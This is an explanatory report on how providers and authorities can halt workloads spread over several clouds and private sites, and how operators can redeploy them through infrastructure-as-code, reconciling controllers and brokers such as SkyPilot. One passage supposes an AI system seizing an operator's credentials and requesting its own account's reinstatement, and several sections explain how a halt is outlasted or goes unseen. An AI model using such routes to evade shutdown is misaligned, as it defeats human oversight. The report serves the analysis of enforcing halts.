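# Halting a workload that runs on several clouds and private sites

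## Workloads on several providers, and what one provider can switch off

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and network capacity over the internet. A company that rents them out is a provider, and the industry calls the three largest, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, hyperscalers. A workload is a program or service that a customer runs on the rented machines, together with the data and machines it needs. Examples include a website, a deployed AI model and a training run. The customer who owns and directs a workload is its operator.

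Large operators often keep one workload in several places. In a multi-cloud deployment, the workload is spread over two or more providers or can move between them. A hybrid deployment combines rented cloud with machines the operator owns. Both make the workload harder to stop. A halt here means a deliberate act by a provider or a public authority that stops a workload at one or more sites. It works only where the provider or authority controls something the workload needs. The operator can start the workload again at a site the halt did not affect, which is called redeployment. The effect of one provider's halt therefore depends on exactly what that provider can switch off and what the operator has prepared elsewhere.

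### One service at three sites

Suppose a company sells machine translation. It rents machines from AWS and Google Cloud and owns a cluster (a group of servers that work together) in its own building.

At each hyperscaler the company chooses one or more regions. A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world, far enough from the other regions that a flood or a grid failure in one leaves the rest running. The company rents under an account, which ties machines, permissions and bills to one customer. The closest equivalent is a project at Google and a subscription at Microsoft. Suspending an account cuts it off in every region at once. A company that runs its service in Frankfurt, Virginia and Singapore under a single AWS account is therefore protected against a flood in one region, but not against AWS suspending the account. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production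 Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* draws this lesson from Google's suspension of a hosting company in May 2026.

A control plane is the software that determines what runs where. It starts and stops machines, assigns network addresses and checks permissions. Each provider has its own, and the translation company probably runs another on top to divide incoming requests among the three sites. Machines can keep working for a while if they lose contact with their control plane, but nobody can replace failed machines or add new ones until contact is restored.

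The owned cluster could instead be in a colocation hall, where the company would install its own machines and rent space, power and network links in someone else's building. The hardware and software would be the same, but the landlord would be able to turn off the power.

### Four arrangements, by what survives

What still runs after the company loses AWS depends on what it has put at its other two sites. Google Cloud's *Hybrid and multicloud architecture patterns* separates redundant patterns, in which the same application runs in several environments, from distributed ones, in which different components run in different environments. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* subdivides the redundant patterns by how much is ready in advance. AWS wrote its guide for customers who switch between its own regions, and some of the speed it describes comes from AWS products such as the Aurora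 database, which can switch to a second region in less than a minute. A customer who switches to Google Cloud instead has to find or build a substitute, but the guide's ranking of the options from fast to slow still applies.

The most expensive arrangement keeps all sites active. The translation company serves customers from AWS, Google and its own cluster at the same time, and if AWS becomes unavailable, the other two keep serving them. AWS points out that this involves no failover, because nothing has to start. The return time (R), meaning the time from a halt until the workload is serving again elsewhere, is close to zero. However, the remaining sites need enough spare capacity for the whole load. In one common design that is also called "active", every site answers read requests but only one accepts changes to the data, so if that site is lost, another must be promoted before customers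 can save anything.

With a warm standby, one site does most of the work while a second site, prepared in advance to take over, runs a smaller but complete copy. The copy can serve some customers immediately but must grow to handle full production. AWS also describes a more minimal version, the pilot light, in which databases stay running and up to date while the application servers are loaded but switched off. A pilot light cannot serve customers until a person or script turns the servers on. How far a standby site can grow depends partly on the provider that owns it, because providers set quotas on how many machines an account may start. AWS warns customers to check in advance that their quotas are high enough for full production.

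The cheap option is to keep nothing running at the second site and rebuild from code and backups. The operator stores copies of its data along with infrastructure-as-code, files that software uses to build the machines, networks and services the workload needs. AWS's *Defining your DR strategy* allows up to 24 hours for a rebuild within AWS, with the loss of some hours of recent data. To rebuild on another provider, the operator must also keep its backups somewhere the halted provider does not control, because it cannot use backups inside a suspended account.

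Other deployments put different functions at different providers. In Google's standard example, the part of an application that customers see runs in the public cloud, and the databases behind it run on the operator's own premises. The translation company might keep its website at Google, its translation model at AWS and its customer records on the owned cluster. There is no redundancy, because a translation needs all three sites. Spreading the service this way makes it easier to stop, since any one site can halt it until the operator rebuilds the missing part somewhere else. Yearly downtime also rises from under 9 hours to about 26 if each part works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, because the whole service then works only 0.999³ of the time, or about 99.7%.

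Real deployments mix these arrangements. A company may run its website at two hyperscalers at once but keep a single customer database that both copies of the site use. The database is then a shared dependency, a component that the parts of a workload at different providers all need, and whoever controls it can stop the whole workload.

### Why operators spread out, and how many do

*Slack AI: The Path to Multi-Cloud* describes in unusual detail how the messaging company Slack came to run language models on more than one cloud. Slack began running them on AWS in 2023 and found that the accelerators it wanted, chips built for AI computation such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, were often unavailable. Its engineers later built automatic fallbacks from one model to another and from one AWS region to another. Slack was still exposed to a failure of AWS as a whole, and some leading models were available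 only on rival clouds. By early 2026 it had added Google Cloud. Its routing software now monitors each model endpoint for slow responses and errors, diverts traffic when a threshold is crossed, and sends a few requests to that endpoint until it recovers.

Slack built this router for outages, but a router of this kind reacts to a halted endpoint exactly as it does to a broken one, even if nobody at the company has decided to evade a halt.

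Other motives are commercial or political. In *Appendix I* of its cloud market investigation, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) argues that providers have more reason to offer good terms to customers who can take their work elsewhere. Cost and the resilience of the building were the joint top reasons for using colocation, each chosen by half of the 119 respondents to that question in Uptime Institute's *As capacity demands surge, operators rethink cloud strategies* (2026). *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that few large organisations are comfortable moving everything out of their own data centres. It cites data sovereignty, regulation and the fear of lock-in, and notes growing scrutiny of American hyperscalers by customers and regulators in Europe and elsewhere. Some operators fear being cut off. In finance,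 rules on dependence on a few suppliers also encourage firms to spread their workloads.

But using several clouds is expensive. An operator may pay to store the same data twice and to keep machines half idle, and Google Cloud warns that setting up and running such a deployment takes significantly more effort. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) also cites the fees that providers charge for moving data out and the differences between their services. Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a given year.

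Estimates of how many operators use several providers depend heavily on the source. In a survey of 753 cloud decision-makers, Flexera (2026), a software company, found 73% using hybrid cloud and 33% using several public and several private clouds at once. Its *2025 State of the Cloud Report* (2025) put hybrid cloud use at 70% and the average number of public clouds per organisation at 2.4. The CMA, which is sceptical of such surveys, objects in its *Appendix C* that Flexera's 2023 figure of 87% for multi-cloud included customers with one public cloud and one private one, and that the respondents came from a commercial panel that may not resemble cloud customers in general.

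The CMA based its own estimate on the customer records of AWS, Microsoft and Google. In 2023, the latest year it examined, 7.5% of customers spent at least $1,000 with two or more of the three, and those customers accounted for about 41% of spending. The share of customers using more than one provider was around 2% among those spending less than $10,000 a year and 50–60% among those spending more than $20 million. Using several hyperscalers is therefore rare overall but common among very large customers, whose workloads an authority is presumably most likely to want stopped.

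Data-centre surveys also show hybrid use. Enterprises told Donnellan and colleagues that 46% of their workloads ran in other companies' facilities in 2026 and 44% in data centres they owned. In the smaller Uptime Institute survey from late 2025, 40% of enterprise operators had moved at least one production application from public cloud to their own or colocated machines in the previous year.

None of these figures measures how many operators could survive the loss of a provider. The closest is an older Flexera result, which BetaNews' *Managing spending is the biggest cloud challenge* reported in 2024. The most common use of several clouds was to keep separate applications on separate clouds, which 57% of respondents did, and failover between clouds came second. Running one application on a second cloud does not protect another that runs only on the first. Flexera's 2026 commentary similarly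 describes much multi-cloud use as unintentional, perhaps the result of mergers and of teams choosing their tools separately. The figures also combine every kind of failover, from a warm standby to an untested plan.

In the CMA's spending data, customers with two clouds typically spend about 80% of their money on one and 20% on the other. If that money pays for a single workload, a halt at the larger provider leaves a site about a quarter as large to carry the load. But the CMA could not tell whether the two clouds ran the same workload or were connected at all.

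### What a provider can do to stop a workload

Suspending the account is the broadest measure, and its effects differ between hyperscalers. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a suspension shuts down existing workloads and locks users out, and Google marks the project for deletion after nine months. According to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, a disabled subscription loses its virtual machines and temporary network addresses, and its storage becomes read-only. An AWS suspension appears to be less disruptive to running machines. In *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, a thread on AWS's support forum, David C explains that every command the customer sends will fail, but that AWS does not immediately terminate running machines or delete data. If suspension works this way in practice, the operator loses control of the workload but the computation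 may continue, so a provider that wants to end it has to stop the machines as well.

Providers usually keep a suspended customer's data for weeks or months. AWS gives customers 30 days to have an account reinstated, then closes it and deletes the contents 60 days later. Resources can be lost sooner by accident. In *Billing restored but Compute Engine resources missing*, Odunsi (2025) describes paying an overdue Google bill and finding the company's virtual machines gone. A reply in the thread explains that some resources may not be fully recoverable once a billing account has closed. Suspension and deletion don't affect anything outside the account, including backups at another provider, infrastructure-as-code files on an engineer's laptop and any account the provider has not connected with this customer. Microsoft's read-only storage might even let an operator copy out its data, which is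 most of what a rebuild requires.

Stopping the machines is narrower and quicker. It ends computation and erases working memory, but the disks remain, and the operator can still start new machines unless the provider also suspends the account. Many operators run software that replaces any machine that stops, so if the provider does nothing else, new ones may be running minutes later.

A provider can also cut the network. To the translation company's customers this looks like a complete halt, because no request gets through, but the machines keep running. That is harmless for a website, whereas a training run that already has its data on site could continue for days. Cutting the network also stops the operator from copying anything out, including model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model), which stopping the machines alone does not do.

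Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove they may give orders. When a provider revokes the ones it issued, the operator loses control of that provider's site. However, programs already running there generally keep running, and short-lived tokens may stay valid until they expire unless the provider blocks those too. Revocation does not affect credentials from a rival provider or the keys to the building the operator owns.

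The last measure is to disable encryption keys. Hyperscalers encrypt stored data and usually hold the keys in their own service. If the provider disables a key, nobody can open the disks and databases it protects. A machine that has already unlocked its disk may keep running until it restarts, so the effect may be delayed. The provider can re-enable a disabled key with one command, but deleting the key permanently destroys that copy of the data. An operator that manages its keys outside the provider, or keeps a second copy of the data under a different key, loses only the use of the data at this site.

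### How far each owner's reach extends

These measures work only where the provider runs the site. Some providers also supply and maintain hardware on the customer's premises. Google, for example, sells such machines as Google Distributed Cloud. Connected models depend on the provider's cloud for their control plane or for logins and updates. Disconnected models, which militaries and intelligence agencies favour, carry their own control plane and work with no link to the provider. To halt a workload, the provider can send a command to a connected model, but it can only withhold future help from a disconnected one.

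| Site | What someone can switch off, and who | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own cloud | The provider: account, machines, network, credentials, encryption keys | Data and code that the operator keeps elsewhere |
| Provider-managed hardware on the operator's premises, connected | The provider, while the link is up: remote commands, logins, updates, keys held in its cloud | Power and the building; often, programs already running if the operator unplugs the link |
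| Provider-managed hardware on the operator's premises, disconnected | The provider: updates, support, spare parts | Everything now running |
| Colocation | The building's owner: power, network links, physical access | Software, data and keys |
| Operator's own data centre | No provider, apart from any cloud service the site still relies on | Nearly everything |
| Rival cloud | The rival only | Everything, from the first provider's side |

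A colocation owner can cut the power to a cabinet but cannot log in to the machines, pick out one program among the forty on them, or check afterwards what the tenant has copied. A hyperscaler has no control over the operator's own data centre, with one exception that matters more often than it should. If the cluster there needs a login or decryption key from AWS each time it starts a program, AWS can stop it from starting any more.

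### What a provider can see

A provider knows how many machines its own part of a workload uses, what that part costs, and how much data leaves and to which addresses, but not what is running at those addresses. Linking a customer's activity across providers is hard even for a regulator with several customer lists, and a single provider has only its own. To count multi-cloud customers, the CMA had to request lists from three competitors and match them by name, using software that tolerated small differences such as a missing "Ltd". It didn't count companies that had registered under an entirely different name at each provider. It also couldn't tell a customer whose clouds worked closely together from one whose subsidiaries used different clouds with no contact between them.

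A provider can see some clues that a workload could continue elsewhere. Steady traffic to a rival's addresses may mean that a database is copying itself to a standby site, and a dedicated link between two clouds suggests that something important crosses it. But the same traffic could come from ordinary analytics or from an archive. The absence of traffic proves even less, because an operator that plans to rebuild from code and backups may have sent out its last copy the night before and have nothing running at the second provider. The second provider can't easily tell either, because it sees a customer start several hundred machines, which customers do every day, and has no reason to link them to a halt elsewhere.

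An authority that wants the workload to stay down must therefore find the new site. The halt time (H) is the time the authority needs to find a newly started site and have it stopped.

### Who holds the controls

One and the same suspension can end a workload or merely move it, depending on who is in charge of the remaining sites.

In the first case, the operator cooperates. AWS halts the translation service, the company accepts the decision, and its engineers shut down the copy at Google and the company's own cluster. The halt then covers every site the company controls, including those AWS cannot reach. The order of steps still matters, because if automatic failover is on when AWS halts the service, the company's router will move customers to Google before the engineers can shut down the copy there.

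An operator that resists can still use its valid contracts and credentials at the other sites, and it can open new accounts, perhaps through a subsidiary with a different name. AWS has no control over any of this. Google might not want to intervene, or might not even hear of the matter.

In the remaining case, an AI system has taken over the operator's controls. The company may want the workload stopped as much as the provider does, but the AI system holds the credentials and commands the control plane. Providers already deal with account takeovers by people. Google Cloud's abuse guidance says that cryptocurrency mining in a customer's project usually follows a compromise such as a leaked credential, and it tells the customer to check the activity logs, end the mining, secure the account and appeal any suspension. That advice assumes the rightful owner can still log in. AWS also handles suspended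 accounts through email and the billing page, so an AI system with access to the company's mailbox and payment card could request reinstatement itself.

In this case, though, the provider has the company's help, which it lacks when the operator resists. The company's staff know, or can work out from old invoices, which other providers hold accounts in its name. They can telephone Google and prove their identity with documents, which an intruder can't do with just a stolen password. They can also go into their own building and unplug the cluster.

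## How infrastructure-as-code rebuilds a workload at another provider

If AWS suspends the translation company's account, the files that describe the service are still on the engineers' laptops. Whether the engineers can rebuild the service at Google from those files depends on how much of the service the files cover and how much in them is specific to AWS.

### From a file to running machines

The best-known infrastructure-as-code tool is probably HashiCorp's Terraform. OpenTofu is an open-source fork, a separate project that started from a copy of Terraform's code, and the two still work in much the same way. SE Radio's *Christian Mesh on OpenTofu* (2025) covers the licence changes that led to the split.

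An engineer first writes a configuration that lists the machines, networks and services that should exist, and the software works out the steps to reach that state, as HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* explains. A configuration might list a private network, ten machines inside it and a load balancer, which divides incoming requests among the machines. The engineer doesn't have to specify that the network comes first, because Terraform works out the order from the references between items. It creates independent items at the same time.

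Terraform's core program contains nothing specific to AWS or Google. A plug-in for each cloud turns the configuration into commands that the cloud's control plane accepts. HashiCorp calls these plug-ins "providers", a word most people use for the cloud companies. According to HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?*, thousands of plug-ins exist, and one configuration can use several of them, so a single file can describe machines at both AWS and Google.

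When Terraform creates a machine, it records the machine's identity in a state file. The configuration might call the machine "translator" while AWS calls it i-abcd1234, and the state file links the two names. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* says that early prototypes relied on labels attached to the cloud resources instead, which failed because some resources, and some whole clouds, don't support labels. The state file also records which resources depend on which, so that Terraform can delete them in a safe order after an engineer removes them from the configuration.

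Before it changes anything, Terraform checks what is running in each cloud, compares that with the configuration and prints a plan of what it will create, change or delete. An engineer approves the plan, and the apply step carries it out. In an empty account, the plan is to create everything in the configuration. A rebuild therefore uses the same commands as adding one machine.

HashiCorp's *How Can Terraform Help With Multi-Cloud Disaster Recovery?* promotes Terraform for rebuilding a workload at another provider. It argues that an operator who can build a replacement site in ten minutes may not need to keep a standby site running. But the operator needs a separate configuration for the second cloud, because the one written for the first will not work there.

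### Why a file for AWS does not work at Google

This is how the translation company might ask AWS for one machine with eight Nvidia A100 accelerators:

```
resource "aws_instance" "translator" {
  ami           = "ami-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890"
  instance_type = "p4d.24xlarge"
}
```

And this is roughly the same request to Google:

```
resource "google_compute_instance" "translator" {
  name         = "translator"
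  machine_type = "a2-highgpu-8g"
  zone         = "us-central1-a"
  boot_disk {
    initialize_params {
      image = "debian-cloud/debian-12"
    }
  }
  network_interface {
    network = "default"
  }
  scheduling {
    on_host_maintenance = "TERMINATE"
  }
}
```

Almost every word in the file has changed, though the language is the same. Each company has its own name for the machine, and Microsoft's is Standard_ND96asr_v4. The code that starts with "ami" identifies a disk image in one AWS region and can't be used at Google. The last setting lets Google stop the machine for maintenance, which is required because Google can't move a GPU machine to other hardware while it runs.

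Networks, permissions and databases differ more between providers than machines do. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025), a paper on writing infrastructure-as-code with language models, points out that some quirks of an environment surface only at the plan or apply step. An operator that first applies its Google Cloud files on the day of a halt will have to deal with those quirks during the halt.

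Teams usually handle the differences with modules, which are reusable pieces of configuration with defined inputs and outputs. The translation company would write one module for AWS and another for Google. Both would take the same inputs, such as the number of machines and the version of the translation model, and both would return the finished site's address. A short shared configuration calls one module or the other, so an engineer can move the service by changing a few lines there.

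Most of the work is writing the second module and keeping it up to date. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said that expanding the company from one cloud to two took a year of painful engineering (Lazarus, 2026, *SkyPilot, from Databricks’ cofounder, raises $20M to be the Switzerland of AI*). An operator that starts this work after a halt could be down for a long time.

### The portable layer

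The programs that run on the machines are easier to move than the machines' descriptions. Engineers pack each program into a container image, a file that holds the program and the libraries it needs. Kubernetes, an open-source system, runs containers across a cluster and replaces those that crash. It follows files called manifests, which specify which images to run and how many copies. AWS, Google and Microsoft sell Kubernetes as a service, and the translation company can also install it on its own cluster. A manifest that specifies twelve copies of the translator means the same thing at all of these sites.

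Many teams add a controller such as Argo CD, which keeps a cluster matched to a code repository. When an engineer changes a manifest in the repository, the controller applies the change to the cluster. If its self-healing option is on, it also reverses manual changes to the cluster. An engineer can fill an empty cluster at a new provider by connecting it to the controller, which then installs everything in the repository.

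*How-to — cross-cloud disaster recovery*, a runbook for Azure customers who want a standby at AWS, combines these layers. The Azure site uses Bicep, Microsoft's infrastructure language. For AWS, the engineers write separate Terraform files weeks in advance and leave them unapplied. When somebody declares an emergency, they apply the files, start the machines, connect the previous night's copy of the data and deploy the same container images that ran at Azure. Only a few cloud-specific application settings differ, such as the database address and storage bucket name. After testing, the engineers redirect customers to AWS.

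The runbook's target is eight hours from the declaration to the first production traffic, compared with its estimate of 24 to 48 hours for an operator with backups but no prepared code. Both figures are planning estimates, but they suggest that preparing the code in advance saves 16 to 40 hours.

Some parts of a workload don't transfer between providers, even when both run Kubernetes. *EKS vs GKE*, an unsigned comparison of Amazon's and Google's Kubernetes services, gives load balancers and the permissions that let programs use other cloud services as examples. A sample report in Google Cloud's *Amazon EKS Migration Assessment* rates services that store no data as simple to move. It rates a service that relies on an Amazon database as moderate, because engineers must reconfigure the database.

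Google has a commercial interest in making such moves easy. One Google Cloud tutorial uses Terraform to deploy an application to Amazon's and Google's Kubernetes services, then shifts traffic to Google in steps while both sites run. A halted operator cannot move traffic gradually, because its AWS site is already down. More recently, Google Cloud's *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in October* announced an AI agent for migrations from Amazon's Kubernetes service to Google's. In Google's *Intent to Infrastructure*, the user describes the wanted result in ordinary language, and an agent generates and applies the configuration. If these agents work well on large applications, an operator without a second module may be able to produce one in much less than the year Databricks took.

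### Controllers that repair a halt

Terraform acts only when a person or a script runs it. Two other open-source tools, Crossplane and Cluster API, work continuously. Crossplane extends Kubernetes so that engineers can declare a cloud database or network the same way they declare a program. Cluster API does this for whole Kubernetes clusters and the machines in them. In both tools, a controller repeatedly compares what engineers declared with what exists and acts on any difference, a process called reconciliation.

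A halt creates this kind of difference. Suppose the company has declared ten machines at AWS, and AWS deletes three of them because they break its rules. The controller finds seven machines and requests three more. The declaration has no entry for machines that AWS removed on purpose, so the controller responds to the halt as if it were a breakdown, as Slack's router does.

Cluster API lets engineers set a limit on how many machines may be unhealthy at once, above which the controller stops replacing them. The limit is meant to avoid making a large outage worse, since when most machines fail at once, the cause is usually something new machines won't fix. A halt that stopped nearly every machine would therefore prevent the controller from replacing them, but it would still replace machines if only a few were removed.

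Reconciliation moves a workload to another provider only if a person or another program changes the declared location. If AWS suspends the whole account, the controller's requests fail, but it keeps sending them to AWS because the declaration places the machines there.

If the controller runs inside the suspended account, the company may lose control of it along with the machines. If it runs on the company's own cluster, it can keep maintaining the site at Google, and it will start rebuilding the AWS site as soon as AWS lifts the suspension, unless an engineer has deleted the declaration. An authority that wants the workload to stay down therefore needs to stop the controller as well as the machines.

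### Brokers that choose the cloud

Software can also choose where a workload runs. In *The Sky Above The Clouds*, a 2022 white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Chasins, Cheung and colleagues proposed software called an intercloud broker. A user would submit a job and say what matters most (price, speed or the country where the data stays), and the broker would choose the cloud. The paper calls this arrangement sky computing.

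The broker would keep a catalogue of each cloud's services and prices. An optimiser would use it to draw up a plan, and other components would move the data, rent the machines and restart any part that failed. If the planned machines were unavailable, the optimiser could produce a new plan. In the paper's main example, a broker removes personal details from a dataset at Azure, trains a model on Google's accelerators and serves the model from AWS. Chasins and colleagues estimated that splitting a job this way could make it two to three times cheaper and faster than running it on one cloud.

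They did not expect every job to become portable. AWS alone offered more than 200 services, and the largest clouds had little reason to agree on common standards. Only services offered by more than one cloud would be open to competition. After a halt on AWS, a job that uses only those shared services can move to another cloud, but one that needs a service unique to AWS stays down until somebody rewrites it.

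The paper also suggested that a broker might contract with the clouds itself, pay them and bill the user. The broker would then be the cloud company's customer. If an authority ordered Google to halt the translation company's workload, Google might find no account in the translation company's name.

The same Berkeley lab built SkyPilot, an open-source tool, as a first version of the idea for AI and other heavy computing. The user writes a short file that specifies the accelerators, the code and the commands to run. SkyPilot tries the cheapest location first, and if the request fails, it tries the next. SkyPilot's *Provisioning Compute* shows a 2024 request for eight A100s. After the user confirmed the launch, SkyPilot did the rest automatically. It first tried Azure, which was cheapest at $27.20 an hour but had none available. It then tried Google at $29.39, failed in one zone (a separate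 part of a region) and succeeded in the next. AWS, at $32.77, would have been the third choice.

SkyPilot's designers planned for shortages, and the documentation lists two causes of failure, a lack of machines and a lack of quota. A suspended account would presumably also count as a failed request and send SkyPilot to the next location. SkyPilot's *Command Line Interface* describes an option to retry indefinitely until a cluster is up, so an operator who leaves it on has in effect ordered a redeployment in advance.

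If the user restricts a job to AWS, SkyPilot retries only within AWS. According to SkyPilot's *Concept*, the tool starts machines only in accounts and clusters that the user already has. It cannot sign up with a new provider after a halt.

### SkyServe

SkyPilot was originally built to launch jobs. In 2024 the same lab added SkyServe, which keeps an AI model available by running several copies of it, called replicas, in different regions or clouds. Mao, Xia and colleagues built it to run on spot machines (*SkyServe*, 2025). These are spare machines that providers rent out for 8% to 50% of the normal price and can take back at any time, with at most two minutes' warning. A provider that takes back a spot machine deliberately stops part of a customer's workload, even if only for commercial reasons, so SkyServe's record is some evidence of how well software copes with small halts.

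SkyServe keeps one list of zones where machines seem to be available and another of zones where the provider has recently taken machines back. When it loses a replica, it moves that zone to the second list and starts a replacement in the cheapest zone on the first, preferring zones where it has no replica yet. If fewer than two zones remain on the first list, it moves all the zones back to that list.

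It also rents more spot machines than it needs and covers any shortfall with machines at the normal price. Let *N* be the number of replicas the service needs, *E* the number of spares and *S* the number of spot replicas that are ready. The number of normal-price replicas that SkyServe tries to run is

*O* = min(*N*, *N* + *E* − *S*).

If the service needs four replicas and has two spares, SkyServe aims for six spot replicas. It runs no normal-price replicas when all six spot replicas are ready and three when only three are ready. If every spot machine disappears, it runs four normal-price replicas, enough for the full service.

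Mao and colleagues tested this for about 22 hours with 133,000 requests. With a version of the Llama 2 model, SkyServe failed to answer 0.34% to 0.62% of requests. An AWS tool that kept one normal-price machine and looked for spot machines in a single region failed on 36% when spot machines were scarce. A setup with only spot machines in one region failed on 49% to 94%. SkyServe cost 43% less on average than using only normal-price machines.

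These live tests ran only on AWS, in three regions, so suspending one account could have cut off every replica. The results are good evidence that software can replace machines a provider takes back while the account is in good standing, but the tests did not cover moving to another provider after a suspension.

According to SkyPilot's *Serving Models*, SkyServe also relies on a single small machine in one cloud to manage the replicas and pass users' requests to them. If that cloud halts the machine, users lose access even to replicas still running at other providers. A high-availability mode restarts the manager after a crash, but only if the Kubernetes cluster it depends on stays up.

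### Where the tools stand in 2026

In April 2026 SkyPilot's documentation still described SkyServe as in beta and advised against using it for outside customers. In June SkyPilot introduced Endpoints for production use. Endpoints treats Kubernetes clusters in several clouds and private sites as one pool. When a cluster fails, Endpoints recreates the replicas on healthy clusters, and the service keeps the same web address. Endpoints is in early access, though the company reports that leading AI teams already use it in production.

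SkyPilot, the older tool for launching jobs, is better established. It lists more than 20 supported clouds, along with Kubernetes and other systems that operators run on their own machines. SkyPilot's *Trusted by top AI teams* reports that the online shopping company Shopify runs all its AI training through the tool. In July 2026 the Berkeley team launched a company around the software with $20 million in funding, and SiliconANGLE's *SkyPilot nabs $20M to ease AI infrastructure management* (2026) describes the company's paid version. Anyscale, another company with roots in the same lab, offers a similar fallback that tries the next location on a list when the first has no machines.

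*SkyNomad* (2026) automatically moves long AI jobs between regions, choosing each region by price and by how long a spot machine is likely to last there. In tests on records of real availability at AWS and Google, its costs were within 12% of the lowest possible.

For AI jobs, a good part of the 2022 proposal now exists. Stoica, who also co-founded SkyPilot, told Lazarus that every AI lab now calls five or ten cloud providers on its first day to find enough GPUs. Stoica was promoting a product, but if this is roughly right, many AI developers already have the accounts that SkyPilot cannot open for them, and so are better prepared for a halt. An ordinary business application with a large database gets much less help from these tools and still depends mostly on modules that its engineers wrote in advance.

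### What breaks a rebuild

A rebuild may first run into trouble because the operator kept something essential with the halted provider. HashiCorp's *State* recommends keeping Terraform's state file in shared remote storage, which for an AWS customer is often a storage bucket in the same AWS account. Terraform can build the new site without the old file, because the site will consist of new machines and Terraform can start with an empty state file. Losing the old file matters more if part of the workload survives elsewhere, because Terraform may then build duplicates of what is still there.

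If a single Terraform state file covers both AWS and Google, a suspended AWS account can block a rebuild at Google. By default, HashiCorp explains, Terraform queries every resource in the file before each plan. AWS rejects those queries when the account is suspended, and the plan stops with an error. Engineers can turn the queries off or limit the plan to the Google resources, but they have to know this under pressure. Keeping a separate state file for each cloud avoids the problem.

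Encryption can also prevent a rebuild. State files may contain passwords, and OpenTofu has been able to encrypt the files since version 1.7 (Linux Foundation, *OpenTofu Launches 1.7 Release Including Long-Requested State Encryption*). If the key is in AWS's key service, a copy of the file on a laptop can't be decrypted after a suspension. GitLab, which makes a platform for storing and deploying code, warns that its software must be running to decrypt the state files it stores, so a company that needs those files to rebuild GitLab itself can't read them. GitLab recommends backing up whatever the rebuild requires, or using a second installation that shares no point of failure with the first.

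Container images and secrets need copies elsewhere too. If the images are only in AWS's registry, the new cluster at Google has nothing to run until engineers rebuild them from source code. If the passwords for the payment system are only in AWS's secrets store, the new site may start but be unable to take payments. The Azure runbook copies secrets to AWS in advance. However, the company's engineers log in to the AWS account through Microsoft's identity service, so they might be unable to reach the standby if Microsoft blocked their logins as well as the company's machines. The runbook is written for an outage, in which Microsoft is not trying to stop the company.

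Infrastructure-as-code does not shorten the wait for a new account or a higher quota. A provider may check a new customer's identity and payment details, and it often sets low initial limits on scarce accelerators. A Terraform file for 200 machines fails if the account is limited to eight. Terraform also does not find enough accelerators or copy the data, and those tasks can be harder still.

Some services have no equivalent at other providers. Chasins and colleagues cite Google's BigQuery database and AWS's Inferentia accelerator. If the translation company had adapted its model to run on Inferentia, its engineers would have to adapt it again for Google's machines. A company that avoids such services can move more easily, but it gives up features and sometimes lower prices, whether or not a halt ever happens.

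Finally, the code may be incomplete or out of date. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Firefly, a company that sells tools for managing such code, in which 6% of practitioners reported that their code covered all of their infrastructure. Anything an engineer set up by hand, such as a firewall rule or a permission, will be missing from the rebuilt site. Some gaps, such as a missing monitoring dashboard, would not keep a service down, but most of the other 94% will have some repairs to make by hand.

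Drills reveal these gaps while the original site is still running. The Azure runbook calls for one every quarter, in which engineers build a copy of a workload at AWS, restore its data, send it some traffic and correct the Terraform files wherever they didn't match what the copy needed. If a team skips two drills in a row, the runbook advises assuming that the restoration will fail.

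## Moving data, model weights and accelerator capacity

The translation company can use infrastructure-as-code to order two hundred machines at Google, but it has to load its customer records and model weights onto them before it can serve anyone. If the model needs accelerators, Google must also have some available to rent.

### How long a copy takes

The shortest possible time for a copy is

transfer time = size ÷ bandwidth.

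Storage sizes are in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, so the transfer time is the size multiplied by eight and divided by the link speed. A 1 TB file of model weights, enough for about 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, is 8 trillion bits and takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, over a 10 Gbit/s link. A 10 PB archive takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over 9 days, at 100 Gbit/s and about three months at 10 Gbit/s.

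Both cases assume that the link runs at its full rated speed throughout. Real copies are slower, because other traffic shares the link or the disks at one end can't keep up. But an operator rarely needs everything at once, and only the data that the service needs to start counts towards the return time (R). The translation company, for example, could reopen with its weights and current customer accounts and fetch ten years of old translations later.

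### Copies made before the halt

Copying the data in advance removes the wait. The first full copy may still take 9 days, but the service keeps running meanwhile, and afterwards only the changes have to cross the link. For a large archive, the volume of changes can still be large. If 1% of 10 PB changes each day, the link has to carry 100 TB a day, an average of 9.3 Gbit/s. A 10 Gbit/s link would barely keep up, and after a one-day interruption it would need almost two weeks to clear the backlog.

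A copy that lags by an hour is missing the last hour's changes. For the translation company, these might be new orders and payments, which exist only inside the halted account. The company can avoid the gap with a synchronous copy, in which the database confirms each change only after both sites have stored it. Every change then waits for a round trip between the sites. If the link fails, the database must either reject new changes or accept them without updating the second copy.

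Lag is less of a problem for AI workloads. The weights of a finished model don't change, so a copy stays complete until the company releases a new version. A training run regularly saves a checkpoint, a set of files from which training can resume. If the newest checkpoint outside the halted provider is three hours old, the operator has to pay to repeat three hours of computing, but loses nothing irreplaceable.

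If the only copy of the data is inside the halted account, the bandwidth in the formula is zero, however fast the link, because the account rejects every request or the provider has disabled the disk's encryption key. Microsoft's read-only storage for disabled subscriptions may be an exception. Otherwise the operator has to win an appeal, reconstruct the data from other sources, or reopen without it.

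### Transfer fees and the EU Data Act

Cloud providers charge much more for data that leaves than for data that arrives, which Chasins and colleagues describe as part of a strategy to lock customers in. FAST LTA (2026), a storage company, gives standard rates of about $0.05 to $0.09 per gigabyte for sending data out over the internet. At those rates, moving 1 TB of weights costs $50 to $90, and moving 10 PB costs $500,000 to $900,000. Fees might therefore discourage an operator from keeping a second copy of a huge archive, but hardly one of a model.

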